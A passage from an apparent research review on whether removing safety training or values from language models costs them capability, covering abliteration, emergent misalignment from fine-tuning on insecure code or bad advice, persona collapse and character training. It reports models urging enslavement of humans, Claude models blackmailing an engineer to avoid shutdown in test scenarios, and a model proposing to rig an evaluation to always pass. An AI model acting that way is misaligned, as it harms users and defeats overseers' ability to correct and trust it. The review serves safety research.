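Xie and colleagues also found that as few as ten examples were enough to get the model to refuse effectively. They take this to mean that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. This agrees with the evidence from Zhao and colleagues that models recognise harm separately from refusing. If so few examples are enough, much of the damage in these experiments probably came from training for longer than necessary.

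Newer studies also suggest that the trade-off depends on how developers train models to be safe. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, compared four sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning mode off and on. Turning it on raised the share of unsafe answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, although the weights were identical. They then trained a different model, with 3 billion weights, to be safer while penalising large changes from its starting weights. It gave fewer unsafe answers and kept most of its mathematical ability. They tested this on only one model and say that the method may not work as well on others.

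Reasoning models can be among the safest. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 open models under attack and found that the three safest were gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and gpt-oss-120b, all of which reason before they answer. The researchers credit the models' ability to reflect on a request, but the developers also used different data and methods, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of reasoning. It does show that a model can reason well and refuse reliably if its developer trains it for both.

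### Would stripping a model give the ability back?

If safety training makes a model less capable, undoing that training might improve its capabilities. This would be the opposite of entanglement, and someone who wanted to misuse the model would get one that was both willing and more capable.

So far, there is little sign that uncensoring a model restores capability lost in safety training. Llama 2 gained 1 point on each of two tests when Lermen and colleagues retrained it. R1 1776 scored about the same as the original R1, and the largest average gain among the 42 models that Young edited was 0.9 points. These gains are far smaller than the 31 points that Huang and colleagues' model lost when it was trained to give short refusals.

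Large developers may avoid most of the capability loss from safety training. They have better data than the academic teams, can mix safety examples with mathematics and code, and would notice if a model lost half its ability. If they do avoid the loss, removing a finished commercial model's safety training would recover little capability.

The loss of capability from safety training might also remain after the refusals are removed. Suppose safety training lowers a model's score from 60% to 50% by teaching it to think for less time about everything. Abliteration could remove the refusals but leave the short thinking in place, so the score would stay at 50%. Clumsy retraining could lower it to 45%. The model would then have lost ability both when it gained its values and when it lost them, but neither loss would mean that the values themselves helped or harmed its reasoning.

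The earlier model with two weights, in which skill was a + b and the tendency to refuse was a − b, illustrates the same point. If both weights begin at 2, skill is 4 and refusal is 0. A developer can raise refusal to 2 by cutting b to 0, which halves skill, or by setting a to 3 and b to 1, which keeps skill at 4. Xie and colleagues seem to have found something closer to the second route by changing the wording of the training examples. A large safety tax, like a large loss from stripping, shows that one method greatly reduced capability, and someone else may find a method that reduces it less.

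To find out whether stripping restores ability, researchers need to score the same model before safety training, after it, and after stripping. Developers rarely publish the first version, but the developers of OLMo 3 have released copies from several stages, and Latif and colleagues measured the safety of twelve of them. Safety rose and fell from stage to stage, but each stage also changed other things about the model, which makes the effect of safety training hard to isolate. Isolating it would require two copies trained in the same way, except that only one saw the safety examples. If the safety-trained copy scored lower and stripping closed the gap, refusals would be reducing ability. If it scored as well or better, and careful stripping always lowered its score below the other copy's, refusals would be supporting ability.

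## Emergent misalignment: replacing the whole character

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. It changes the model's character, whereas a model that has only lost its refusals can keep the rest of its character. Experiments on emergent misalignment come closest so far to testing what a model can still do after losing its values. Scores on short tests of knowledge and mathematics usually fall by 0 to 3 points, although a few models lose more. Some models also become worse at writing coherent answers and keeping to a role.

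### The insecure-code experiment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security hole. The retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. They then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some proposed that AI should enslave humans, and one suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a hitman. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

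GPT-4o also acted as the judge, scoring each answer from 0 to 100 for harm and, separately, for coherence, meaning whether it made sense and stayed on topic. The researchers discarded incoherent answers before counting the harmful ones, so the 20% includes only harmful answers that were also coherent. Coherence is a weak test of capability, however, because a model can write fluently about algebra and still get it wrong. The main article gives no scores for general knowledge or mathematics.

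Emergent misalignment was nearly absent in weaker models, reached about 20% in GPT-4o and rose to about 50% in the more recent GPT-4.1. If values became harder to change as models grew more capable, the rate should have fallen. This trend concerns how well values persist, and it leaves open how much ability GPT-4.1 lost when its character changed.

### Refusals and character come apart

For comparison, Betley and colleagues trained one group of models on secure code and another on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it, for example to teach a class about security. Neither group became broadly misaligned. Since the second group learned from the same insecure code, the researchers suspect that the model picks up on the intent the examples imply, which is malicious when an assistant secretly adds security holes to a stranger's program but not when it writes them for a teacher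 who asked.

They also compared the insecure-code models with models fine-tuned to stop refusing. The models without refusals complied with harmful requests but did not become malicious in general. The insecure-code models did become malicious, yet they still refused most explicit harmful requests. Because refusals and character can change separately, the small capability losses measured in abliterated and uncensored models are weak evidence of how much capability a model would lose if its character changed. Fine-tuning on insecure code is also of little use to most misusers, since the model still refuses most of their requests.

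Emergent misalignment doesn't depend on post-training either. Betley and colleagues trained a base version of a Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights on the same two sets of code. Because it answered every question with code, they embedded their questions in a small web program. The version trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, higher than the post-trained model's under the same conditions, while the version trained on secure code did not. Betley and colleagues urge caution about the exact rates, because a malicious script is both insecure code and a sign of bad character. But a base model has no settled assistant character to lose, so training on insecure code must do more than remove what post-training added. It probably draws on characters that the model learned from its pre-training text.

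### Bad advice in place of bad code

Insecure code is an awkward way to study the effect, because a model trained on code may answer ordinary questions with code. Researchers have since built cleaner "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology for models deliberately given a fault in order to study it. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless recommendations about extreme sports. Each dataset produced models that gave harmful answers well outside its own subject, up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights, and one with 1 billion weights still gave coherent answers about 95% of the time.

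Misalignment and coherence both tended to rise with model size in those experiments, though misalignment did not in Google's Gemma models. Larger models therefore seem to take on a bad character more readily and play it more coherently. Losing the original character doesn't seem to break the model, since a broken model should become less coherent as it becomes more misaligned.

Betley and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who used incorrect answers written by people as well as synthetic ones. Both caused broad misalignment, but with the human-written answers it was strongly correlated with incoherence. Real mistakes are presumably messier than the polished bad advice that a language model writes on request, so results from synthetic data may understate the damage that a careless attempt to strip a model's values would do.

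### Why a bad character is easier to learn than a bad habit

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad medical advice and nothing else, but this seldom happens. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that a model learns the narrow habit only when training also penalises it for changing its answers on other subjects. For a change of the same size, the general bad character fitted the training examples better than the narrow habit did, and it held up better when the researchers disturbed the weights. It also had more influence on the model's predictions of ordinary pre-training text, which suggests that it was already more useful for prediction before this training.

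A toy example shows why training mostly changes the model's overall character. Suppose that a shift of g in that character and a shift of m in something that affects only medical answers together make the model's medical advice worse by 3g + m. Training moves each quantity in proportion to its effect, so g moves three times as fast as m. After a step of 0.3 in g and 0.1 in m, the advice is worse by 1.0, and 0.9 of that comes from the overall character. The model now gives bad advice on every subject, because changing its overall character was the fastest way to make its medical advice worse.

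Wang and colleagues found direct evidence of such a character. They identified a pattern of internal activity that appears when a model reads quotations from morally questionable characters in its pre-training text. Strengthening the pattern made a model more misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment. Training on insecure code strengthened the pattern.

If fine-tuning mainly brings forward a character that the model already knows how to play, there is little reason to expect it to destroy the model's skills. The change should also be easy to reverse, and Wang and colleagues found that a small amount of further training on harmless examples greatly reduced the misalignment, even when the examples covered a different subject.

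### Test scores after a change of character

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured ability directly in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, on replies to ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance. One version of each model was trained on replies from an openly malicious character, and another on replies that were incorrect but not malicious. They then tested both versions and the original models on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

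In both model families, the malicious models scored almost exactly what the originals had scored, while the models trained on incorrect advice did worse across the sciences, social sciences and humanities. The incorrect advice seems to have damaged what those models knew. The malicious models' scores are strong evidence that a model doesn't need a good character to use its knowledge, at least in models of this size. However, Su and colleagues report the changes in a chart without exact figures, so the malicious models may have lost a point or so.

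In this study, models trained on incorrect advice showed almost no misalignment, whereas Turner and colleagues found that bad advice alone could make up to 40% of a model's answers misaligned. Perhaps this study's advice was wrong in subtler ways. The comparison between its two sets of models is still useful, because the models trained on incorrect advice kept their character but scored lower, while the other set changed character and kept its scores.

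### Training down one value at a time

A malicious character replaces all of a model's values at once, but Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, tried to lower one value and leave the rest alone. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values, which include benevolence, security, achievement and conformity. They had three open-weight models rate statements about these values from 1 to 6, then fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each value, training it to give that value the lowest rating and the other nine their usual ratings.

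On statements the models had not seen, the rating for the chosen value fell by an average of 2.3 to 2.6 points, and the ratings for the other values moved by only 0.2 to 0.6. Capability scores, averaged over the ten copies of each model, changed as follows:

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, one value lowered | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, one value lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 68.1% | 65.9% | 80.4% | 80.3% |
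| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 67.1% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.0% | 71.6% | 88.6% | 87.2% |

All six scores fell, by between 0.2 and 2.3 points. Fine-tuning of any kind can do this, so the losses may have nothing to do with values. The researchers trained control copies on the same survey with the ratings unchanged, but they measured the losses against the original models, so the figures still include the general effect of training. Averaging over ten copies also hides whether lowering benevolence reduces the scores more than lowering, say, hedonism.

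Results from the three models suggest that the training, rather than the lost value, caused the drop. If losing the value had caused it, the drop should be largest in the models whose values changed most. Nie and colleagues asked the models to judge everyday disputes posted on Reddit and measured how far their judgements moved in the direction that the lowered value would predict. Qwen3 8B moved by 18.5 percentage points, Llama 3.1 8B by 10.6 and Falcon3 7B by 5.1, yet Falcon lost the most on MMLU. Three models are too few to settle the matter.

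The disputes also show that such a change can be shallow. Lowering conformity reduced the models' ratings of it in the survey, but did not shift their judgements as expected in any of the three disputes. If stripping a value from a model only changes its questionnaire answers, testing that model can't show how losing the value would affect its capabilities.

In one of their tests, a value did support performance. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark consists of text adventure games in which a model earns points for reaching goals and collects penalties for unethical behaviour. When the researchers lowered the value placed on achievement, all three models' game scores fell, by 3.1 to 9.6 points. This probably reflects motivation rather than skill, since a model that places no value on accomplishment has less reason to chase points. Lowering achievement also reduced ethical violations. Lowering the value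 placed on power raised one model's game score and reduced the other two. The researchers tested only achievement and power in these games, so there is no matching result for benevolence or any other moral value.

### Characters that lose their consistency

Evidence that fine-tuning damages the model comes from its ability to play characters, which ordinary exams don't test. On the account above, fine-tuning moves the assistant towards a darker character and leaves the model's other characters intact. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) contrasts this with an account in which fine-tuning also damages the mechanisms the model uses to represent characters, so that it becomes worse at playing any of them.

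To test this, they instructed models to play 100 different people and answer a questionnaire about moral judgements, with ratings from 0 to 5. Each model answered each of 30 questions ten times in each role, which gave 30,000 ratings. They did this for four models in three versions: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code and one fine-tuned on secure code. Robustness measures how consistently a model answers in the same role:

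robustness = 1 / (average standard deviation of the ten answers to a question).

If a model's answers vary twice as much as before, its robustness halves.

Costa and Vicente reported an average fall in robustness of 65% in their summary of the study for ICML, a leading machine learning conference, while the secure-code control lost only part of its robustness. The full paper, which covers a slightly different set of models, gives a fall of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code. In a single model, a 75% fall means that answers vary four times as much as before, and a 60% fall means two and a half times as much. The insecure version lost more robustness than the secure version in all four model families.

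Most of the damage therefore came from fine-tuning on code, whether or not the code was secure. Training on insecure code added to the damage and made the answers vary more widely. When a secure-code model's answers varied, most differed by a single point, whereas the insecure-code models' answers more often differed by two or more. After insecure training, GPT-4o gave answers at least four points apart to 109 of the 3,000 combinations of role and question, compared with two after secure training and none in the original model.

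Insecure-code models also gave more extreme answers. In GPT-4o, the share of ratings at 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code, and to 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. This may account for part of the loss of robustness, because a model that switches between two opinions will vary by one point if it expresses them as 2 and 3, and by five if it expresses them as 0 and 5. Costa and Vicente instead treat polarised and inconsistent answers as two signs of the same collapse.

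They looked for a similar change inside Qwen3 235B by recording its activations while it prepared to play each of 1,000 characters. If the model represents those characters in many different ways, the activations should vary along many directions. A standard measure of this is the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances),

with one variance for each independent direction. If four directions each have a variance of 1, the ratio is 16/4 = 4. If one has 3.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, the total is the same but the ratio is about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one line. In the insecure version, the characters spread over fewer effective directions than in the original or the secure version, most clearly in the last layers. Each version came from a single training run, so the difference could partly reflect that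 run.

Costa and Vicente tested all four model families on a sample of 228 MMLU questions and found no statistically detectable drop in accuracy in any of them after insecure training. They also asked GPT-4o to look up numbers in a shuffled table, using the same answer format as the questionnaire. Every version got all 300 answers right, so the inconsistency can't come from a failure to follow simple instructions.

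Playing many characters is a skill that matters for writing fiction or simulating customers, and it seems to suffer when a model's own character goes bad. It is unknown whether this skill has any bearing on reasoning. The sample of 228 questions is also small. A model that scores 85% on it has a standard error of 2.4 points, so a true loss of 3 points would usually go undetected. Two of the four model families did score about 2.3 points lower.

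### Ability and misalignment on the same models

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured capability and misalignment together on a larger scale in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. For their benchmark, EMERGE, they fine-tuned eight open-weight models separately on each of 13 sets of harmful examples. For 12 of the sets, they also trained a control on the same questions with good answers. They tested each of the 104 harmful fine-tunes for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, using only questions outside the subject it was trained on.

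For each behaviour they calculated how much of the remaining room for misbehaviour the training had filled:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A model that deceives in 20% of answers before training and 60% after has a shift of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Capability is the average of three tests: GSM8K, IFEval and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions on school science. The averages for each model over the 13 sets of examples were:

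| Model | Shift towards misalignment | Capability change (points) | Change in share of coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
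| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Capability and misalignment seldom changed together. Only two of the eight models lost more than 5 points, the threshold at which Domingues and colleagues flag a result as possibly confounded. One of them, Ministral 3 14B, was also the most misaligned. The other, Gemma 3 4B, lost nearly as much capability but was no more misaligned than the larger Gemma 3 12B, which gained 1.3 points. Five models scored slightly higher after harmful training. The average loss across all eight was 1.4 points, but the six models other than Ministral 3 14B and Gemma 3 4B gained about 0.3 points on average.

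The results for Ministral 3 14B and Gemma 3 4B show the risk of generalising from one model. Ministral had both the largest change of character and the largest loss of ability, but Llama 3.3 70B had the second-largest change of character and lost only 1.7 points. A researcher who had studied only Ministral might have concluded that the two effects were inseparable.

Qwen3.8 27B hardly changed, but its good behaviour may mean only that the training had little effect. The method adjusted only some parts of each layer, and this model's unusual design puts much of its processing in parts the method did not reach. EMERGE also found no clear relation between misalignment and model size, whereas Turner et al. and Betley et al. reported that misalignment rises with size.

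The losses depended on the training examples as well as the model. On ARC-Challenge, the average score fell by 10.6 points after training on bad legal advice, about 4 points after bad medical or financial advice, and 0.4 points after insecure code. Training on wrong mathematical answers lowered GSM8K scores by 22.6 points, but the researchers leave that figure out of their capability averages because the test covers the same subject as the training. These patterns fit what Su and colleagues found on MMLU. Training on examples full of wrong facts or wrong working damages a model's knowledge, especially in areas close to the subject the examples get wrong.

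The results for a set of examples written to express an evil character are harder to reconcile with that account. Training on them lowered GSM8K scores by 6.1 points on average and left IFEval scores almost unchanged. Su and colleagues found near-zero changes after malicious training, but they tested knowledge, not arithmetic. A malicious character could make step-by-step work less reliable without affecting recall, or a few fragile models could account for the whole drop. Training on bad legal advice lowered GSM8K scores by nearly as much (5.6 points), so the drop isn't specific to evil characters. Of the 11 sets of examples for which GSM8K is a fair test, eight lowered the score, and the average change was a loss of 2.5 points.

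Across the matched pairs, training on harmful examples lowered capability by 1.36 points, while training on the harmless controls raised it by 0.14. The 1.5-point difference is the best available estimate of how much the harmful content itself lowers capability. It averages over several ways of changing a model's character, most of which also taught the model falsehoods, so the effect of changing character alone is probably smaller. Each combination of model and examples was trained only once, and the averages don't account for how much another run might differ.

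### When incompetence looks like malice

A model can give a harmful answer because it is malicious or because it is confused. If it recommends the wrong dose of a drug, for example, an automated judge that sees only the answer can't always tell whether the error was deliberate. A loss of ability could therefore be scored as misalignment, making misalignment and lost ability seem connected when only ability had changed.

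The usual defence is to discard incoherent answers, but this can also distort the result. Suppose 10 of a model's 100 answers are misaligned, a rate of 10%. If training then turns 30 of the harmless answers into gibberish and the judge discards them, the rate rises to 10 out of 70, or 14%, although the model gives no more misaligned answers than before. In EMERGE, the share of coherent answers fell by more than 10 points in six of the eight models. Qwen3 8B lost 26.5 points of coherence while its capability rose by 1 point, so the rest of its results come from a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set of answers.

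Domingues and colleagues tested in two ways whether lost capability could explain the misalignment. They focused on the four of their eight behaviours that depend on a reference answer, such as repeating a falsehood, because ignorance could inflate the shift in those. Across all the fine-tuned models, the correlation between the shift in each behaviour and the change in capability ranged from −0.04 to −0.27, so misalignment tended to rise as capability fell, but only weakly. They also compared the harmful fine-tunes with matched controls, whose capability differed by only a point or two. The four behaviours shifted by an average of 0.26 in the harmful versions and −0.02 in the controls, a gap too wide for such a small difference in capability to explain.

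The scoring is a weaker point. Two language models judged every answer, and a person labelled a sample to check them. The judges' agreement with the person averaged about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was only 0.44 and 0.36 for deception, which rose in every model and shifted more than any other behaviour in nine of the 13 sets of examples. These figures are rough because the sample contained only about 22 answers for each behaviour.

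A change of persona can also be mistaken for a loss of ability, because the new persona may give wrong answers and lower the capability score. This mistake matters more for measuring how much capability a model loses along with its values. The 22.6-point fall after training on wrong mathematics could mean that the models had lost the ability to do the sums, or that they had taken on the character of someone who gets sums wrong but could still do them if asked to answer as a careful teacher. Brief retraining on a few good examples from another subject would help to tell the two apart.

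### What multiple-choice tests miss

Two of the findings that most clearly suggest the loss of capability is small, from Su and colleagues and from Costa and Vicente, rest on MMLU. MMLU is a poor test of reasoning because most of its questions reward recall more than a chain of argument. A model could also keep answering multiple-choice questions correctly and still do worse at long tasks, as with the retrained Llama 2.

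Even a perfect exam might not measure the new character's ability, because that character doesn't answer every question. Betley and colleagues found that misalignment is stronger when a question resembles the training data. The insecure-code version of GPT-4o gave harmful replies more often when asked to answer as a Python string, and the same change exposed misalignment in models that had seemed normal. They also trained GPT-4o on number sequences written by a model instructed to be evil, and misalignment was strongest when their questions used the same format as the sequences. A model trained on malicious health advice may therefore take a biology exam in its original character, in which case its MMLU score would not measure how well the malicious character can think.

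Most work so far tests character with open-ended questions and ability with exam questions. A better experiment would measure both in the same answers. Researchers could give a misaligned model long problems in the style of its training, such as planning a budget or debugging a program, and have experts score each solution for competence and intent. A skilful, malicious solution would directly prove that the model can think well without its old values. If skill dropped only in the malicious answers, that would be the first good evidence that it can't.

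None of these studies tested the hardest reasoning, such as the competition problems and graduate-level science on which Yamaguchi and colleagues found the largest losses after abliteration. Costa and Vicente ran Qwen3.5 with its reasoning mode off, and EMERGE's hardest mathematics is school-level, where the best models make few mistakes. Most of the models were also small or medium-sized.

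## Why deeply trained character might be harder to separate from ability

The models that researchers have stripped mostly had little character beyond a helpful manner and a habit of refusing. A developer who trains values more deeply, and at the same time as skills, might produce a model that becomes less capable when those values are removed. There are three arguments for this. Values that were present while a model learned a skill may have become part of the skill. Pre-training text may portray bad people as incompetent, so that a model pushed towards a bad character performs badly. And some traits, such as honesty about evidence, may simply be ways of reasoning well. There are serious objections to each argument, and most experiments on deeply trained character have measured whether the character persists rather than how much ability a model loses along with its values.

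### Values that were present while the model learned

Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to repair software, and gives a high score only if the repair works and the model's account of it is true. The model may learn to rerun the tests before reporting success, because that is an easy way to avoid a false report. Rerunning the tests also catches mistakes in the repair. If someone later trained the model not to care whether its reports were true, it might also stop rerunning the tests, and its repairs would get worse.

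Training strengthens whatever in the network helped produce high-scoring answers, so a value that helped could become part of how the skill works. On this view, how much of the training is devoted to values matters less than whether the same training produced both the values and the skill. A short course of safety training given after a model has learned to code can't shape how it learned to code, which would explain why refusals can be removed with so little loss of ability.

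The main reply is that a useful habit can remain after the value that produced it is gone. Rerunning tests helps a malicious programmer as much as an honest one, and if a model lost the habit, a little further training on successful repairs would probably restore it. A model may learn skills in a general form that it can use for any aim, in which case someone could change its aims without removing its skills.

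Many tasks also don't depend on values. A correct proof earns the same score whether or not the model cares about anyone, so training on proofs doesn't reward connecting mathematical ability to values. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that a model already produces some of the time, so much of its ability must come from pre-training, before it had a settled character.

Training that shapes character can be quite separate from training that builds ability. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* ranked 265 values in OLMo 3 7B, an open model, after each stage of its training. It used 43,960 questions that each forced a choice between two values, and another model judged which value the answer favoured. The rankings changed most when OLMo learned from examples to follow instructions and when it learned to prefer some answers to others. They changed least in the final stage, reinforcement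 learning, which rewarded only answers that a program could check. The researchers suspect this is why the change was small.

OLMo's values were present during that last stage, but the rewards didn't depend on them. The study measured OLMo's values but not its ability, so it can't rule out that the skills learned in that stage came to rely on those values anyway. The argument is more plausible for a model whose developer rewards skill and character in the same task, as in the software repair example.

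### Villains who get things wrong

Persona dependence could arise if the cruel and dishonest people in pre-training text mostly bungle their plans and argue badly. A model pushed into such a character might then do the same, even if reasoning itself doesn't require good values.

Further training could break this link. Suppose a stripped model acts like an incompetent villain 70% of the time, getting 50% of its answers right, and like a competent villain 30% of the time, getting 90% right. Its overall accuracy is 62%. Suppose each round of training on mathematics then makes each character more common in proportion to how often it is right. Accuracy is 67% after one round. After five, the competent villain appears 89% of the time and accuracy is 86%. Because the training rewarded only correct answers, it made the model more capable without improving its values.

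Developers already use a great deal of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which may have weakened any link between character and ability before anyone strips a model's values. The link may also be weak from the start when the bad character a model adopts is a machine. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, suspect that Anthropic's models learned from science fiction to expect bad behaviour from AI systems. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Rogue computers in science fiction tend to be brilliant, so a model that falls back on imitating them would probably not become less capable.

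One experiment does seem to show a bad character losing ability. Maiya and colleagues tested three of their trained characters on five multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. One character was devoted to human flourishing, one was loving, and one was a saboteur that hid harm in helpful-looking advice. The average score over the five tests changed as follows, in percentage points:

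| Model | Flourishing | Loving | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.4 | −1.3 | −10.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.5 | +1.0 | −3.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +1.1 | +1.6 | −3.5 |

The saboteur did worst in every model. In Llama, it lost 13.5 points on MMLU and 17.3 on ARC-Challenge. But many of its training examples were subtly wrong answers to factual questions, because the character's written description calls for plausible but misleading information. Maiya and colleagues think the losses may be by design. The pattern across tests fits this explanation. Qwen's saboteur lost 19.1 points on TruthfulQA but only 0.6 on MMLU, and its average over the four tests other than TruthfulQA barely changed.

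Su and colleagues trained models on malicious replies and saw almost no change on MMLU, so malice alone doesn't seem to make a model less capable. It is also unclear whether Llama's saboteur lost its knowledge or only withheld it.

The kinder characters made little difference to scores. MMLU scores in this experiment have standard errors of more than 3 points, and the largest fall for a kind character was about 7 points, in Qwen on TruthfulQA. Maiya and colleagues measured how adding a character affected ability, using a short round of fine-tuning after the models had already learned their skills, but they did not measure the loss from removing one.

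### Traits that are ways of reasoning well

Some character traits seem to be part of good thinking. One is calibration, which means matching confidence to the evidence. A model that lacked it would stop checking a calculation too early or abandon a correct one. A model that is careless about evidence will write worse science. If a developer's idea of good character includes such traits, removing the whole character should make the model less capable almost by definition.

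In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on 15 traits that they consider beneficial. They did not sort the traits by whom they benefit, but most fall fairly clearly into one of two groups:

| Whom the trait mainly serves | Traits |
|---|---|
| Anyone with a task to do | Truthfulness about what the evidence supports; showing assumptions and uncertainty; planning for what could go wrong; keeping options open; exploring alternatives before settling on one; taking initiative in reversible steps; packing useful content into little space; reading the user's situation |
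| Other people | Protecting the weaker party; resisting domination and favouring open process; applying standards that would seem fair if the parties swapped places; preserving people's safety and dignity |
| Some of each | Accepting correction and oversight; staying within the rules that make a task legitimate; handling conflict calmly without giving in |

A fraudster needs some of the same traits as a doctor. Planning a fraud requires calibrated guesses about who will believe a story, attention to what could go wrong and a willingness to drop ideas that don't work, but it doesn't require concern for the victims. A model can even be truthful in one way and not another, reasoning honestly about the facts while lying to the person it is writing to.

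The third argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. It is a good reason to expect that a model would lose ability if it lost the traits that help it do tasks, but a misuser would want to keep those traits. The traits that hinder misuse are mostly concern for other people and respect for rules, and the argument is no reason to think that removing them would make a model worse at chemistry.

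### Whether the two groups come apart

The argument would regain some strength if removing concern for others always damaged the traits that help a model do tasks. Some evidence suggests that traits change together. In *Side Effects of Character Training*, researchers trained models on several constitutions and scored every model against all of them. Most of the models took on the intended values, but other values changed too. If adding one trait changes others, removing one might as well.

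Harmful training seems to move values as a group. The researchers who tracked OLMo's values also examined a Llama model with 8 billion weights after training on bad advice about finance, medicine or sport. The resulting rankings of values were similar, though the three subjects have little in common. Many of the values in their test involved a model's tendency to refuse. When they rebuilt the test with questions and answers that avoided refusals, the values still tended to move together, though less strongly.

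Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for the same thing across finished models. They compared the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests, including tests for deception, flattery and cheating on programming tasks. The average correlation between two tests was 0.107, whereas unrelated scores would have given between −0.019 and 0.029. When they subtracted the part of each score that a model's ability in science, mathematics and coding would predict, the average correlation fell to 0.063. Good behaviour and ability therefore overlap somewhat across these models. Some of that overlap must come from the tests themselves, since a model that knows more will also state fewer falsehoods. The sample is also small and comes from one company.

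Nie and colleagues' experiment is evidence against this, since lowering one value barely affected the other nine, although some of the reductions may have been shallow.

If stripping concern for others made a model careless about evidence, a misuser might also be able to restore its carefulness with ordinary training on accurate, careful work. There is plenty of such material in scientific and technical writing, which rewards calibration and planning without requiring much kindness. The misuser would face a real obstacle only if that training also brought back concern for others.

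### Training good traits alongside skills

The OpenAI study is the closest test of what happens when a developer trains character and skill together. Jagadeesh and colleagues generated realistic conversations in 12 fields, including medicine, law, education and engineering. Each conversation tested one of the 15 traits in a difficult case and had its own list of what a good answer should and should not do. In one, an engineer wants to update the software on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes so that their lights will look brighter for a visitor.

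They then ran reinforcement learning on two copies of a model, using the same amount of compute for each. One copy trained only on the usual tasks. For the other, they replaced 5% of those tasks with the trait conversations. The second copy did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests that others had built for other purposes, by an average of 9.1 points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the second copy was significantly worse on three.

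When Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded the model for good character using only health conversations, it also did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On programming tasks that could be passed only by cheating, its score for honest behaviour rose from 0.136 to 0.400. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten alignment and health tests they checked. The gains must therefore have come from the rewards for good character rather than from the conversations alone.

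Refusals explain only part of the trait-trained model's higher scores. It refused more often than the other copy, 23.9% of the time versus 13.2% on the alignment tests and 2.7% versus 1.5% in everyday conversation. Where neither model refused, it still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests. So the study trained something broader than a refusal habit, as an experiment on deep character needs to do.

The trait-trained model was also at least as capable:

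| Test | Usual training | With 5% trait conversations | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate science) | 71.5% | 76.2% | +4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2% | 71.0% | +4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% | +7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
| Following instructions | 16.4% | 17.6% | +1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

This is the best evidence so far that good character and ability can rise together. The gains in science and software engineering are too large to be noise in the test questions, and the model made them despite slightly less practice on the usual tasks. By contrast, in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, safety training after reasoning training made models much worse at reasoning.

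One published example suggests how traits could help. A user wants to improve a program that detects hateful comments, and the program is judged only on whether it gets a high score. The model without trait training proposed changing the evaluation so that it always returned a high score, while the trait-trained model proposed checking the data and building a better program. On a real engineering task, changing the evaluation would be dishonest and wouldn't improve the program.

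That explanation attributes the higher scores to the task-serving traits, but Jagadeesh and colleagues trained all 15 traits together. Someone would have to train the two groups separately to find out whether concern for others contributed. Jagadeesh and colleagues also report only alignment and health results for the copy they rewarded for general helpfulness, so the conversations themselves might have improved its science and coding whatever the reward. Even if adding the traits caused the gain, removing them might not cause a loss, because the model could keep the skills it learned with them.

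### Resistance to harmful fine-tuning

Jagadeesh and colleagues went on to fine-tune the trait-trained model on inaccurate and unsafe medical advice. For comparison, they gave the same harmful training to a version that had not been through reinforcement learning. The scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell as follows:

| Test | Fall in the version before reinforcement learning | Fall in the trait-trained model |
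|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (quality of medical answers) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
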